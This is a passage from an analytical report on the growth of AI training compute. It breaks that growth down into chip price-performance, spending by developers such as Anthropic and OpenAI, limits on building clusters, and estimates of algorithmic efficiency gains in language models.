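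Hobbhahn and Besiroglu's result depended on which chips they counted. For 26 chips that researchers had used to train well-known AI models, speed per dollar doubled every 2.07 years. For the best-value chip of each month, it doubled only every 2.95 years. They suspected that the first rate was faster partly because early AI researchers used middling chips and later ones bought some of the best available, so their hardware improved faster than hardware in general. They settled on an estimated doubling time of about 2.5 years.

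### Fewer bits per number

That estimate is for numbers stored in 32 bits. Neural networks can work with less precise numbers, and a chip can perform more operations per second on shorter numbers because they need smaller circuits and less data has to be moved. In 2017 Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, also began adding tensor cores, circuits that multiply blocks of numbers at once.

According to Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023), AI chips run 16-bit arithmetic on tensor cores about 8 times as fast, on average, as ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, and 8-bit arithmetic about 13 times as fast. The 32-bit speed of AI chips doubled every 2.3 years, so an 8-fold gain equals about seven years of progress at that rate. Developers who changed formats got this gain almost at once, and the 32-bit trend doesn't include it. But they can only do this a few times, since three halvings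 take a number from 32 bits to 4.

The effect on price-performance is large. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues studied 102 of Nvidia's data-centre chips from 2007 to 2025 in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026). Speed at 16 bits grew 62 percent a year, while launch prices rose 15 percent a year. Dividing 1.62 by 1.15 gives 1.41, and their direct fit also gives growth of 41 percent a year in speed per dollar, a doubling time of two years. At 32 bits the growth was 31 percent a year, which doubles speed per dollar every two and a half years, much as Hobbhahn and Besiroglu had found. (These prices are not adjusted for inflation, so the real gains are a little faster.)

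The 16-bit trend includes a one-time jump. Chips from before 2016 had no 16-bit circuits, so Del Sozzo and colleagues used their 32-bit speed, and the line then rises steeply when 16-bit circuits and tensor cores arrive. Two further variants show how much the choice of arithmetic matters:

- Newer tensor cores can skip multiplications by zero, which doubles their top speed if at least half the numbers are zero in a fixed pattern. Counting this raises the 16-bit rate to 50 percent a year.
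- Some scientific work needs 64-bit numbers. On chips with few circuits for them, 64-bit speed per dollar grew only 5 percent a year, which means doubling every 14 years.

"Huang's law", named after Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang, is an even faster rate of improvement, 25-fold every five years. Del Sozzo and colleagues object that the estimates behind it compare old chips at 16-bit precision with new ones at 4-bit, which makes progress look nearly twice as fast as they found.

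Transistor counts rose more slowly than any of these speeds except the 64-bit one. They doubled every 2.89 years, with an interval from 2.49 to 3.33, across the 42 AI chips that Epoch AI examined. AI chips therefore fell behind Moore's law in the strict sense, although their 16-bit speed per dollar kept pace with it.

### Why Epoch AI's rate moved from 37 to 49 percent

In 2026, Epoch AI raised its headline rate for price-performance growth from 37 percent a year (doubling every 2.2 years) to 49 percent (every 1.7 years). The new figure comes from a different measurement, so the increase doesn't mean that chips started improving faster.

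The older Epoch AI series followed leading graphics chips at their launch prices. It divided the price of a complete Nvidia server by the eight chips inside. The new Epoch AI series covers 24 kinds of chip from several companies. For each quarter from 2023 through 2025, it adds up the top speeds of all the chips sold and divides the total by what buyers paid for them, excluding the price of the servers, so chips that few people bought barely affect the result. To make number formats comparable, the series multiplies each chip's speed by the number of bits, so a chip that runs twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16 has the same adjusted speed at both.

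The 90 percent interval for the new rate runs from 36 to 66 percent, so it includes the old rate. The interval is wide because the series covers only three years and the gains came in a burst. Speed per dollar rose 6 percent a year until mid-2024, while most of the money went to Nvidia's H100 and closely related chips. It then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to the next generation, Blackwell. From the first quarter to the last, it rose 2.5-fold, an average of 40 percent a year. The fitted line is steeper because the rise was concentrated between late 2024 and late 2025.

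A longer comparison supports the higher figure. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's GB300 of 2025 costs 5.5 times as much as its P100 of 2016 but is about 200 times as fast, so it delivers 37 times the performance per dollar. That is also growth of 49 percent a year over nine years, though this compares only two chips.

The adjustment for number format may overstate the performance of the newest chips. According to Del Sozzo and colleagues, Nvidia's B300, the chip in the GB300, performs 14,000 trillion operations per second at 4 bits and 4,500 trillion at 8. Multiplying each speed by its number of bits gives the 4-bit speed a score 56 percent higher, but training often needs more precision than 4 bits. If Epoch AI's score for the GB300 uses the 4-bit speed, switching to the 8-bit speed would lower the fitted growth from 49 percent a year to about 40.

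Prices are another weak point. Epoch AI values the chips that Google and Amazon design at what the two companies pay their manufacturing partners, whereas Nvidia's prices include Nvidia's profit. Google's v6e chip therefore looks almost six times better value than an H100. This difference in pricing affects the level of speed per dollar more than its growth. For the Nvidia chips that Epoch AI lists separately, speed per dollar rose 2.8-fold between the first and last quarters, slightly more than for all chips together.

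Leaving out servers also affects the price of each operation more than the growth rate. In *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) found that a complete server cost 1.54 times as much as its eight chips for the P100 and 1.66 times as much for the A100 of 2020. Counting the whole server would have made each operation much more expensive in both years but lowered the growth rate by only about 2 percent a year.

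| Estimate | Chips | Arithmetic | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbhahn and Besiroglu | 470 graphics chips, 2006 to 2021 | 32-bit | 33 percent | 2.5 years |
| The same, AI chips only | 26 graphics chips | 32-bit | 40 percent | 2.1 years |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | Nvidia data-centre chips, 2007 to 2025 | 32-bit | 31 percent | 2.5 years |
| The same | Nvidia data-centre chips, 2007 to 2025 | 16-bit | 41 percent | 2.0 years |
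| Epoch AI | 24 kinds of AI chip, weighted by sales, 2023 to 2025 | adjusted for bits | 49 percent | 1.7 years |

All of these rates use the top speed on a chip's specification sheet. In AI training, chips reach about 20 to 70 percent of that speed, and a change in this share, called utilisation, can add to the gain or cancel part of it. If utilisation fell from 50 to 40 percent over three years while top speed per dollar grew 49 percent a year, the speed per dollar achieved in training would grow only 38 percent a year.

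Slow memory is a reason to expect such a fall. According to Epoch AI's 2023 figures, the speed at which AI chips exchange data with their memory doubled only every four years, and a chip can't calculate while it waits for data. Yet useful speed can also grow faster than top speed. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year when the world's 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The 4.6-fold figure is for running models, not training them.

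The new series also ends in 2025, before prices rose. *Why compute might get 10x more expensive*, an essay on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, reports that the price of renting computing power at short notice rose more than 40 percent from its low in February 2026. Memory is part of the reason. Its share of the component cost of AI chips grew from 52 percent in early 2024 to 63 percent by May 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. A developer that rents its chips can therefore get fewer operations per dollar than the year before, even though newer chips are better.

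### Pricing a training run

Developers rarely publish what a training run cost, so Cottier and colleagues estimated the cost for 41 models released between October 2015 and December 2023. Each was among the ten largest of its time.

A developer still owns its chips when a training run ends. Cottier and colleagues therefore charged each run only for the value its hardware lost while the run lasted. They assumed that hardware loses about 28 percent of its value a year, as newer chips offer more for the same money. For a run much shorter than a year, this gives

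$$\text{hardware cost} \approx \text{value at the start} \times \text{length of the run in years} \times 0.32$$

The factor 0.32 is the continuous rate of decline that adds up to a 28 percent loss over a year. Suppose a developer uses 20,000 chips for 100 days, or 0.274 years, and each chip costs $30,000 including its share of servers and networking. Buying the hardware costs $600 million, but the run costs $600 million × 0.274 × 0.32, or about $53 million. Cottier and colleagues then added the cost of electricity.

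By this method, training GPT-4 cost $40 million, while buying the hardware cost $800 million. Reports of a model's cost can differ twentyfold just because some count the training cost and others count the full price of the hardware.

The growth rate barely depends on the definition:

| Cost measure | Growth per year | 90 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware value lost, plus energy | 2.4-fold | 2.0 to 2.9 |
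| The same, without Google's chips | 3.0-fold | 2.4 to 3.7 |
| Renting the chips at cloud prices | 2.5-fold | 2.1 to 3.1 |
| Buying the hardware | 2.5-fold | 2.1 to 3.0 |

Costs estimated from cloud prices were about twice as high on average but followed nearly the same trend. Google's chips make a bigger difference, because Google did not sell them during this period and nobody outside the company knows what they cost. Cottier and colleagues estimated what each chip would cost to make and what a comparable Nvidia chip would sell for, then took a midpoint. For Google's fourth-generation chip, the two estimates were $2,203 and $12,119.

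On average, AI chips made up only 44 percent of the cost, the rest of the server 29 percent, networking 17 percent and energy 9 percent. This cost excludes staff and earlier experiments. Cottier and colleagues also estimated the cost of the whole project for four models, including GPT-3 and GPT-4. Researchers' pay, including company shares, made up 29 to 49 percent of that total.

### Dividing up the fivefold growth

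Costs have probably risen faster since 2020. Epoch AI now puts the growth in training costs at 3.5-fold a year. Multiplied by its rate for price-performance, this nearly matches the growth in training compute:

$$3.5 \times 1.49 \approx 5.2$$

In logarithms, spending contributes 1.25 and price-performance 0.40, out of a total of 1.65. Spending therefore accounts for 76 percent of the growth and price-performance for 24 percent. Carey's figures had implied a share of 8 to 24 percent for price-performance, so this result matches his upper estimate.

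The close match is weaker evidence than it looks. The compute figure starts in 2020 and the chip figure in 2023, and Epoch AI's cost estimates usually include servers, networking and energy, which its chip figure leaves out. The series also aren't fully independent. When a developer has published how many chips it used and for how long, those numbers can be used to estimate both cost and compute, so the two estimates will tend to agree.

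The split depends most on the growth rate used for training costs. An Epoch AI table of those costs, which runs to July 2025, is still accompanied by the older rate of 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, spending and better chips together would explain only 3.6-fold growth a year, and spending would account for 54 percent of a fivefold rise.

There are reasons to think 2.4 is too low for recent years. It covers the period since 2016, and AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Master again flatten the trend, because they cost $600,000 and $500,000 when most other models in the table cost less than $100,000. The uncertain prices of Google's chips seem to flatten it too. Comparing two models from the same table avoids both problems:

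| | GPT-3, May 2020 | Grok 4, July 2025 | Growth | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute (FLOP) | 3.1 × 10²³ | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 1,600-fold | 4.2-fold |
| Cost (2023 dollars) | $2 million | $500 million | 250-fold | 2.9-fold |
| FLOP per dollar | 1.6 × 10¹⁷ | 1.0 × 10¹⁸ | 6.5-fold | 1.4-fold |

On a logarithmic scale, spending accounts for 75 percent of the growth between these two models. Epoch AI rounds each cost to one significant figure, so the true share could be anywhere from 70 to 80 percent. Some other pairs would give a less reliable estimate. The table lists Google's 2021 model FLAN at $200,000 for 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is ten times as much computation per dollar as for Grok 4 four years later. The cost probably covers only part of the training counted in the compute figure.

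A reasonable estimate, therefore, is that spending accounts for about three quarters of the growth since 2020. If we replace 1.49 with either end of its interval and attribute the rest of the fivefold growth to spending, that share ranges from 69 to 81 percent.

Price-performance alone has barely outpaced Moore's law, even if the law is applied to computing per dollar instead of transistor counts. Doubling every two years means growth of 41 percent a year, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 49 percent. Over five years, these rates produce 5.7-fold and 7.3-fold growth. The interval for Epoch AI's estimate corresponds to doubling times between 1.4 and 2.3 years, so a two-year doubling time also fits the data. If chips had improved at exactly the two-year rate while spending grew 3.5-fold a year, training compute would have grown 4.9-fold a year instead of 5.2-fold.

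Better chips can matter even when their share of the growth is small, because cheaper operations can lead developers to spend more in total. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) describes this as a case of the Jevons paradox.

### More chips, longer runs and faster chips

Epoch AI also divides the growth into the shares that came from developers using more chips, running them for longer and buying faster ones.

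An Epoch AI study of about 500 AI supercomputers, quoted in ITPro's *$200 billion to build a data center?*, found that the leading machines gained 1.6-fold a year from more chips and another 1.6-fold from faster ones. Together, these gains make the machines 2.6 times as powerful each year. But training compute has grown 4.8-fold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*, so other factors must account for the remaining growth of almost 1.9-fold a year.

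Longer training runs supplied much of it. They account for about a third of the growth, according to the same page, which also gives their rate of increase as 1.4-fold a year. These figures don't agree, because on a logarithmic scale 1.4-fold is only 21 percent of 4.8-fold, and a third would require runs to lengthen about 1.7-fold a year. The 1.4-fold rate may describe a wider group of models or a longer period. Some developers also trained one model across several clusters, as Google did with Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI with GPT-4.5, so the computing used in a single run could grow faster than the largest machine.

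Chip speed has grown faster than price-performance because faster chips cost more. If a developer replaces each chip with one that is twice as fast and twice as expensive, its compute doubles, but the whole increase comes from higher spending. Longer training runs are harder to classify. Under Cottier and colleagues' main method, running the same cluster for twice as long doubles the cost, even though the developer buys no extra chips.

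### What Anthropic and OpenAI spend

Company accounts show spending more directly, though they cover much more than training. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026) puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. OpenAI's spending grew about threefold a year. The 3.5-fold growth in training costs lies between the two companies' growth rates.

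Some of Anthropic's increase reflects higher prices. According to TMTPost's *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%* (2026), a Chinese news report on the company's filing, the bill for the quarter was $9.9 billion, including $5 billion for short-term contracts. These cost considerably more than multi-year contracts for the same computing power, so about half of the spending bought less computation than the total suggests.

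Serving customers also takes a growing share of compute spending. The essay on Patel's website cites an estimate that about a quarter of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 went to running models for users, and its own guess for 2026 is at least half. If total spending tripled in each of those two years while the share left for research and training fell from 75 to 50 percent, spending on research and training grew sixfold, or about 2.4-fold a year.

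So far, revenue has risen along with compute spending. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) estimates that OpenAI's annualized revenue went from $13 billion in August 2025 to more than $40 billion a year later. Its compute spending also grew about threefold. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, twelve times what it had been a year earlier, and its compute spending was 58 percent of that revenue.

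### What could slow the spending

Epoch AI considers training runs of much more than a year unlikely under current conditions, presumably because better chips and methods would overtake a model before it was finished. If runs stopped getting longer and nothing else changed, growth in training compute would fall from 4.8-fold a year to 3.4-fold if longer runs contribute 1.4-fold a year, as estimated, or to 2.8-fold if they supply a third of the growth. Developers could make up the difference only by expanding their clusters faster.

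Building those clusters takes time. An Epoch AI essay with figures up to mid-2025 argues that lead times, the delay between planning a model and releasing it, will slow the growth in compute. Investors don't know whether a thousandfold expansion would pay off, so they are likely to expand in steps and wait for the returns from one step before they pay for the next. Larger steps take longer to build:

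| What a developer needs | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about half a year |
| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| A very large data centre or a power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| An upgraded chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

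The lead time grows by four to five years between $30 million and $300 billion, which is four tenfold increases, so each one adds about a year. Later in the essay the estimate is eight months per tenfold increase, with four months as a plausible lower figure. The difference matters because the delays add up. OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of compute at the time, growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that rate it would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but an extra year for every tenfold increase would push that back to about 2035.

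Measured building times roughly support the table. Epoch AI now puts the typical time to build a data centre that draws a gigawatt, about as much as a million American homes, at 2.1 years. Its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* gives a range of 1 to 3.6 years. The low end is Colossus 2, which xAI planned to build in 12 months after finishing the first Colossus in 122 days. Lead times therefore depend partly on how much a company will pay to build faster. Chip factories are harder to speed up, and they cause the longest delays in the essay.

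The expected slowdown had not reached budgets in 2026. OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on compute that year, up from about $13 billion a year in mid-2025, which is faster than the 2.2-fold growth the essay started from. This doesn't refute the essay's argument, because developers and their suppliers had ordered much of 2026's new capacity one or two years earlier. The essay also allowed that training compute could keep growing fivefold for another year or two if developers moved a larger share of their chips to training.

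Money may limit growth before construction does. Axios expected the largest cloud companies to spend nearly $700 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, some of it on leases and power contracts for later years. *The finances of AI* reports that total capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026, after which they would have to borrow or draw on savings to keep expanding. However, the same page concludes that financing is unlikely to be the first obstacle for Anthropic.

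Even so, if the cost of a training run grew 3.5-fold a year from Grok 4's $500 million, it would pass $200 billion in 2030, Carey's ceiling for the US government. That cost would include only the value the hardware lost during the run, not its purchase price. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* notes that the world's capital spending on AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year.

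The contracts Anthropic has signed imply much slower growth. Citing a filing of 2 November, Rubio-Licht (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s spending exposes AI’s profit problem* that the company has commitments of more than $895 billion, of which about $448 billion falls due before the end of 2030. Not all of this is for infrastructure. If spending rose steadily from the current rate of about $40 billion a year, $448 billion would cover growth of roughly 1.5-fold a year. At fourfold a year, the company would spend it all during 2028. Anthropic can sign more contracts, but it would have to pay for them from revenue that is much less certain than the bills. Its customers mostly pay for what they use, and according to the filing, much of this revenue "is not subject to long-term contractual commitments".

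## Efficiency estimates for language models, from 2024

Bigger budgets and better chips have let developers use about five times as much compute each year, and language models have also come to need less compute for the same performance. The usual estimate of this efficiency gain comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), a study of models published between 2012 and 2023. It found that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a 2.7-fold gain in efficiency a year (interval 1.8- to 6.4-fold), which later writers usually round to threefold.

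Performance here means how well a model predicts text. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Its loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it assigned to the token that came next. A loss of 3 means the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 1 in 20, since e³ is about 20. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues gathered losses for 231 models on three standard collections of text, two of them drawn from Wikipedia. They took most of the losses from published papers and tested some models themselves.

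### Fitting loss to size, data and date

They started from a scaling law, an equation that predicts a model's loss from its size and the amount of text it learned from, and added the date:

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}\,e^{-a(Y-Y_0)} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}\,e^{-b(Y-Y_0)}$$

L is the loss, N the number of parameters, D the number of tokens in the training text, Y the publication date in years and Y₀ a base year. The first term is the loss from having too few parameters, and the second is the loss from having too little text. The exponents α and β set how quickly each term falls as N and D grow. A and B set the overall level and differ between the text collections.

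The exponential factors are the new part. They let both terms shrink over time even if N and D stay the same, at rates a and b. (The original law also has a constant for the loss that no model can avoid. The data could not pin it down, and leaving it out hardly changed the halving time.)

One year of progress multiplies the second term by e^(−b). A developer could get the same reduction by multiplying the amount of text by e^(b/β). In natural logarithms, then, better methods are worth b/β a year of growth in data and, by the same reasoning, a/α a year of growth in parameters. Training compute is about 6 × N × D, so the two rates add. With the fitted values,

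$$\frac{a}{\alpha} + \frac{b}{\beta} = \frac{0.004}{0.068} + \frac{0.036}{0.040} \approx 0.06 + 0.90 = 0.96$$

$$T = 12 \times \frac{\ln 2}{0.96} \approx 8.7 \text{ months}$$

The published 8.4 months is the median over refits on random resamples of the models.

Nearly all of the gain seems to come from better use of data, but this part of the result is unreliable. Neither a nor b is clearly different from zero on its own. When a refit makes one larger, it makes the other smaller, so only their combined effect is reasonably stable. The combined effect also stayed similar when Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues changed the form of the equation. Of about 90 versions, the ten that best predicted models left out of the fit gave a median halving time of 7.8 months, though with a wider interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months.

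A harder problem is that newer models usually had both better methods and more compute, so a fit can't easily separate their effects on the loss. The equation also treats all developers as equally good at any given date. Anson Ho, a lead author of the paper, returned to this assumption in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Epoch AI's February 2026 survey of efficiency estimates. According to the survey, the researcher Parker Whitfill argued that the assumption could bias the result in either direction, and that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower. The survey also reports that, with updated data, the 95 percent interval for the 2024 estimate is 1.5- to 64-fold a year, or halving times of about 20 months to two months.

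### How much came from scale

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues extended their rate, a doubling every 8.4 months, back to 2014 and concluded that by 2023 better methods had the same effect as a 22,000-fold increase in compute. That gain requires 14.4 doublings, which take ten years. The paper elsewhere counts nine years, which would give a gain of only about 7,400-fold. Training compute itself grew about a millionfold over the same period, so effective compute grew 22-billion-fold. On a logarithmic scale, 58 percent of that growth came from more compute and 42 percent from better methods.

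The 22,000-fold figure is an extrapolation. No pair of models in the dataset shows a saving that large, or even one of 10,000-fold.

They also split the improvement between particular pairs of models, with the averaging method that Erdil and Besiroglu had used for image recognition:

| From | To | More parameters and data | Better methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network, 2012 | LSTM, 2016 | 59 percent | 41 percent |
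| Recurrent network, 2012 | Transformer, 2018 | 67 percent | 33 percent |
| Recurrent network, 2012 | GPT-3 | 81 percent | 19 percent |
| Transformer, 2018 | GPT-3 | 93 percent | 7 percent |
| Transformer, 2018 | GPT-2, 2019 | 95 percent | 5 percent |

(Recurrent networks read text one token at a time, and the LSTM is an improved version of them.) According to the paper's summary, scale accounts for 60 to 95 percent of the gains and algorithms for 5 to 40 percent. The share from algorithms fell over time. The halving time did not lengthen after 2018, so the share probably fell because spending on compute rose sharply. The last row is an extreme case because the two models are about a year apart and differ mostly in size, so almost any method would attribute the improvement to scale.

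At the scale of 10²⁵ FLOP, the transformer reduced the training compute needed to match older designs by an estimated factor of 7.2, known as its compute-equivalent gain. That is about two years of average progress. The 95 percent interval, 3.3 to 46, excludes OpenAI's 61-fold figure for translation but includes the corrected figure of 11 or 12.

### Two later fits

Text prediction is a narrow measure of ability, and most single tests become too easy within a few years. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got around this by combining scores from 38 tests into one scale of ability for 179 models. They then assumed that ability C depends on training compute F as

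$$C = k \ln F + q$$

where k is the ability gained from more compute and q is the quality of a model's methods and data. To find k, they used families of models that one developer had trained with the same recipe at different sizes. Only three families had enough data, all of them Meta's LLaMA models, with four models in each. The average k was 0.168. With k fixed, each other model's compute and ability determine its q, which rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models. The compute needed for a given ability therefore fell by a factor of

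$$e^{0.297/0.168} \approx 6$$

a year. Because k divides inside an exponent, modest differences in k have large effects. The LLaMA 2 models gave k = 0.20 and a fourfold gain a year, while the LLaMA 3.1 models gave k = 0.12 and a twentyfold gain. Including the uncertainty within each family, the range is from 1-fold (no progress at all) to 50-fold.

Other choices with the same data move the central figure almost as much:

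| How k was estimated | Models followed over time | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three LLaMA families | most capable | 6-fold | 1 to 50 |
| Three LLaMA families | highest q | 9-fold | 3 to 40 |
| All models with known compute | most capable | 2.7-fold | 1.1 to 6.5 |
| All models with known compute | highest q | 3.5-fold | 2.6 to 4.8 |
| Together with the yearly gain, in one regression | all | 20-fold | 7 to 40 |

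The fourth row has by far the narrowest range, but its estimate is probably too low. Across all models, newer ones tend to have both more compute and better methods, so the fit attributes some of the gains from better methods to compute.

The sixfold estimate passes one rough check. Ability at the frontier rose by about 0.55 units a year. If better methods contributed 0.30 of that, compute had to contribute the other 0.25, so it would have had to grow about 4.5-fold a year at k = 0.168. Epoch AI's figure for frontier language models is fivefold. By this calculation, better methods supplied slightly more than half of the recent gains, a larger share than in the 2024 paper.

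Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, used a much larger sample of 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They fitted scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, and gave each major developer its own term instead of assuming that all developers are equally good. Between the first and last parts of the period, the progress shared by all developers was equivalent to a 7.5-fold increase in compute. The midpoints of those two parts are about 19 months apart, so this is roughly 3.5-fold a year.

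The timing is odd, however, because the estimated coefficient for the middle part of the period is slightly higher than for the last. Taken literally, this means all of the progress happened by early 2024, though the standard errors are consistent with some later gains. The sample also omits reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering and first appeared in late 2024, so it misses one of the main later improvements.

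### Lines through models of equal ability

In the other family of methods, an analyst picks a level of ability and finds the first model to reach it, then each later model that reaches it with less compute than any before. The rate of progress is the slope of a line through those models' compute over time, plotted on a logarithmic scale. These methods don't require an equation for how ability depends on compute.

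As a check, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues tracked the compute needed to match a single model. It halved every 5.9 months for GPT-2 but every 14.9 months for Megatron-LM, a language model from the same year. They preferred their equation because the result depended so much on which model they chose to match.

Aaron Scher used this as the main method in *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, with models from 2023 to 2025. Scher took compute estimates from Epoch AI and ability scores from an index by the testing company Artificial Analysis, and drew a line for each of several ability levels. The mean slope, weighted by Scher's judgement of how much each line should count, was about 60-fold a year, a halving time of two months. The median slope was 16-fold a year. Taking other studies into account as well, Scher expected 20-fold for the following year, with an 80 percent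 interval from 2 to 200.

The mean is so much higher than the median partly because one line had a slope of about 30,000-fold a year. Nobody thinks that methods improved that fast. Such slopes appear because the lines run through only a few models, often released close together. With two models released t years apart, which used compute C₁ and C₂, the annual gain is

$$\left(\frac{C_1}{C_2}\right)^{1/t}$$

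GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used around a fifth of the compute. The compute differed because the two companies trained their models differently, not because OpenAI discovered how to make a fivefold reduction in that month. If the formula is applied to this pair, however, it treats the difference as a month of progress, which compounds to a 5¹², or 244 million-fold, reduction in a year.

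Errors in the compute estimates grow in the same way. If one of the two estimates is off by a factor of two, the annual gain is off by a factor of 1.4 for models released two years apart, 4 for models six months apart and 4,096 for models one month apart.

Differences this large between models are common. Even after allowing for date and developer, Mertens and colleagues found that models at the 90th percentile of efficiency used compute 41 times as effectively as those at the 10th. A trend line drawn through the models that used the least compute depends on extreme cases, so the choice of sample greatly affects the result. In the same data, the compute needed to reach a low score on MMLU-Pro fell 50-fold when only major developers were counted, and almost 8,000-fold when small ones were included.

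Estimates would be more reliable with a longer period and more models per trend line, but the data rarely allow both. Ho, Denain and colleagues drew trend lines for ten overlapping bands of ability and found a median efficiency gain of 10-fold a year, with a range from 2-fold to 400-fold. Moving one band up by a tenth of a unit, about two months of frontier progress, reduced its estimate from 300-fold to 10-fold a year.

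### Why post-training is mostly missing

Developers train a language model in two stages. In pre-training, which until recently used nearly all the compute, the model learns to predict text. Post-training then makes it useful, for instance by rewarding it for correct solutions to mathematics problems. Reasoning models come largely from this second stage.

The 2024 estimate excludes post-training by design. It measures how well a model predicts Wikipedia and similar text, and training a model to solve problems step by step does little to improve those predictions.

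Estimates based on test scores include some of the benefit of post-training, since companies usually test the finished model. But developers publish very little about how much compute post-training takes, so most compute figures cover only pre-training or little more. This can make efficiency gains look larger than they are. Suppose a new model matches an old one that had no post-training, and uses a tenth as much compute for pre-training and the same amount again for post-training. The efficiency gain is fivefold, but an estimate that counts only pre-training would put it at tenfold.

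There is little direct evidence on post-training. According to Ho's survey, early reasoning models brought roughly a tenfold gain in efficiency on some science and mathematics tests. Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, a page that collects its work on the subject, describes this as an improvement as big as the transformer, at least on some tests. But a gain from one invention doesn't give a yearly rate. The only yearly rate for post-training that Ho found was Anthropic's figure of threefold, which the company called informal and did not explain. Multiplying that by threefold for pre-training would give ninefold in total, close to Ho's best guess of tenfold, although Ho did not derive that guess this way.

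### What the estimates support

Ho's best guess covers all training, including post-training, and has an 80 percent interval of 2- to 50-fold a year. Ho adds that the numbers might change from one day to the next, and is more confident of the vaguer claim that efficiency improves "several times per year". One reason is that different methods agree on at least that much. Another is that OpenAI's small 2025 model gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but does far better on MMLU, an older version of MMLU-Pro. Given how scores rose with compute in other GPT models, this implies an efficiency gain of two- to fivefold a year.

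Later work has not narrowed the range. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, pooled four estimates and got only 2.5-fold a year, with a range of about 1.5 to 7.5. Tadepalli was studying how much work AI systems can do on a fixed stock of chips, so the main input was an estimate of efficiency gains in running models rather than training them. That estimate, from *The Price of Progress* (2025), is about threefold a year, inferred from falling prices after allowing for cheaper hardware.

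| Estimate | Gain per year | Range | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli, pooled | 2.5-fold | 1.5 to 7.5 | 9.0 months |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | 2.7-fold | 1.5 to 64 (revised) | 8.4 months |
| Mertens and colleagues | 3.5-fold | none given | 6.7 months |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | 6-fold | 1 to 50 | 4.6 months |
| Ho's survey, best guess | 10-fold | 2 to 50 | 3.6 months |
| Scher, median line | 16-fold | none given | 3.0 months |
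| Scher, weighted mean | 60-fold | none given | 2.0 months |

For comparison, the price-performance of AI chips grew about 1.49-fold a year, doubling every 21 months. Every central estimate in the table is higher, and so are nearly all the others in the literature. Better methods have therefore very probably cut the cost of reaching a given ability faster than better chips have, though three of the ranges extend down to about the chip rate or below it.

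The estimates in the table vary too widely to support a single number. Some of the spread reflects real differences, since the rows cover different years and measure different things. Scher's figures, for example, measure catch-up progress, so multiplying them by the growth in frontier compute would be invalid. But estimates based on the same models and scores also disagree.

Given this disagreement, the data do not show whether better methods or more compute contributed more to the growth in effective compute. If training compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency grows 2.7-fold, better methods account for 38 percent of that growth on a logarithmic scale. If efficiency grows tenfold, they account for 59 percent. Across Ho's 80 percent interval, the share ranges from 30 to 71 percent.

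Policy documents differ just as widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives 2- to 6-fold a year, which matches the original interval from 2024. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could restrain advanced AI, gives 3- to 60-fold. It points out that if rules apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of compute, regulators would have to lower that threshold as efficiency improves. At threefold a year, they would have to cut it to a tenth after about two years, and at 60-fold, after less than seven months.

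## Whether the efficiency gains come from algorithms, data or scale, from 2025

Researchers usually estimate efficiency gains in language models as the improvement that extra training compute doesn't explain. This improvement could reflect better algorithms, better training text or an error in the statistical fit, and some of it might not have appeared if training runs had stayed small.

### When better developers choose different amounts of data

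The equation that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues fitted in 2024 assumes that all developers in a given year have equally good methods. In *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, Whitfill (2025) examines how the estimates can be biased if their methods differ. A developer can learn from small experiments how good its methods are, and use the results to decide how much text to train on. Because the equation includes the amount of text but not the quality of the methods, the fit can attribute the effect of one to the other.

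If the developers with the best methods also use the most text, the fit mistakes the benefit of better methods for an effect of more text and overestimates β, the exponent for data. The rate of progress in using data is b/β, where b is the yearly improvement at a fixed amount of text, so overestimating β makes the rate too low. If the best developers use less text than their rivals, the fit underestimates β and the rate is too high.

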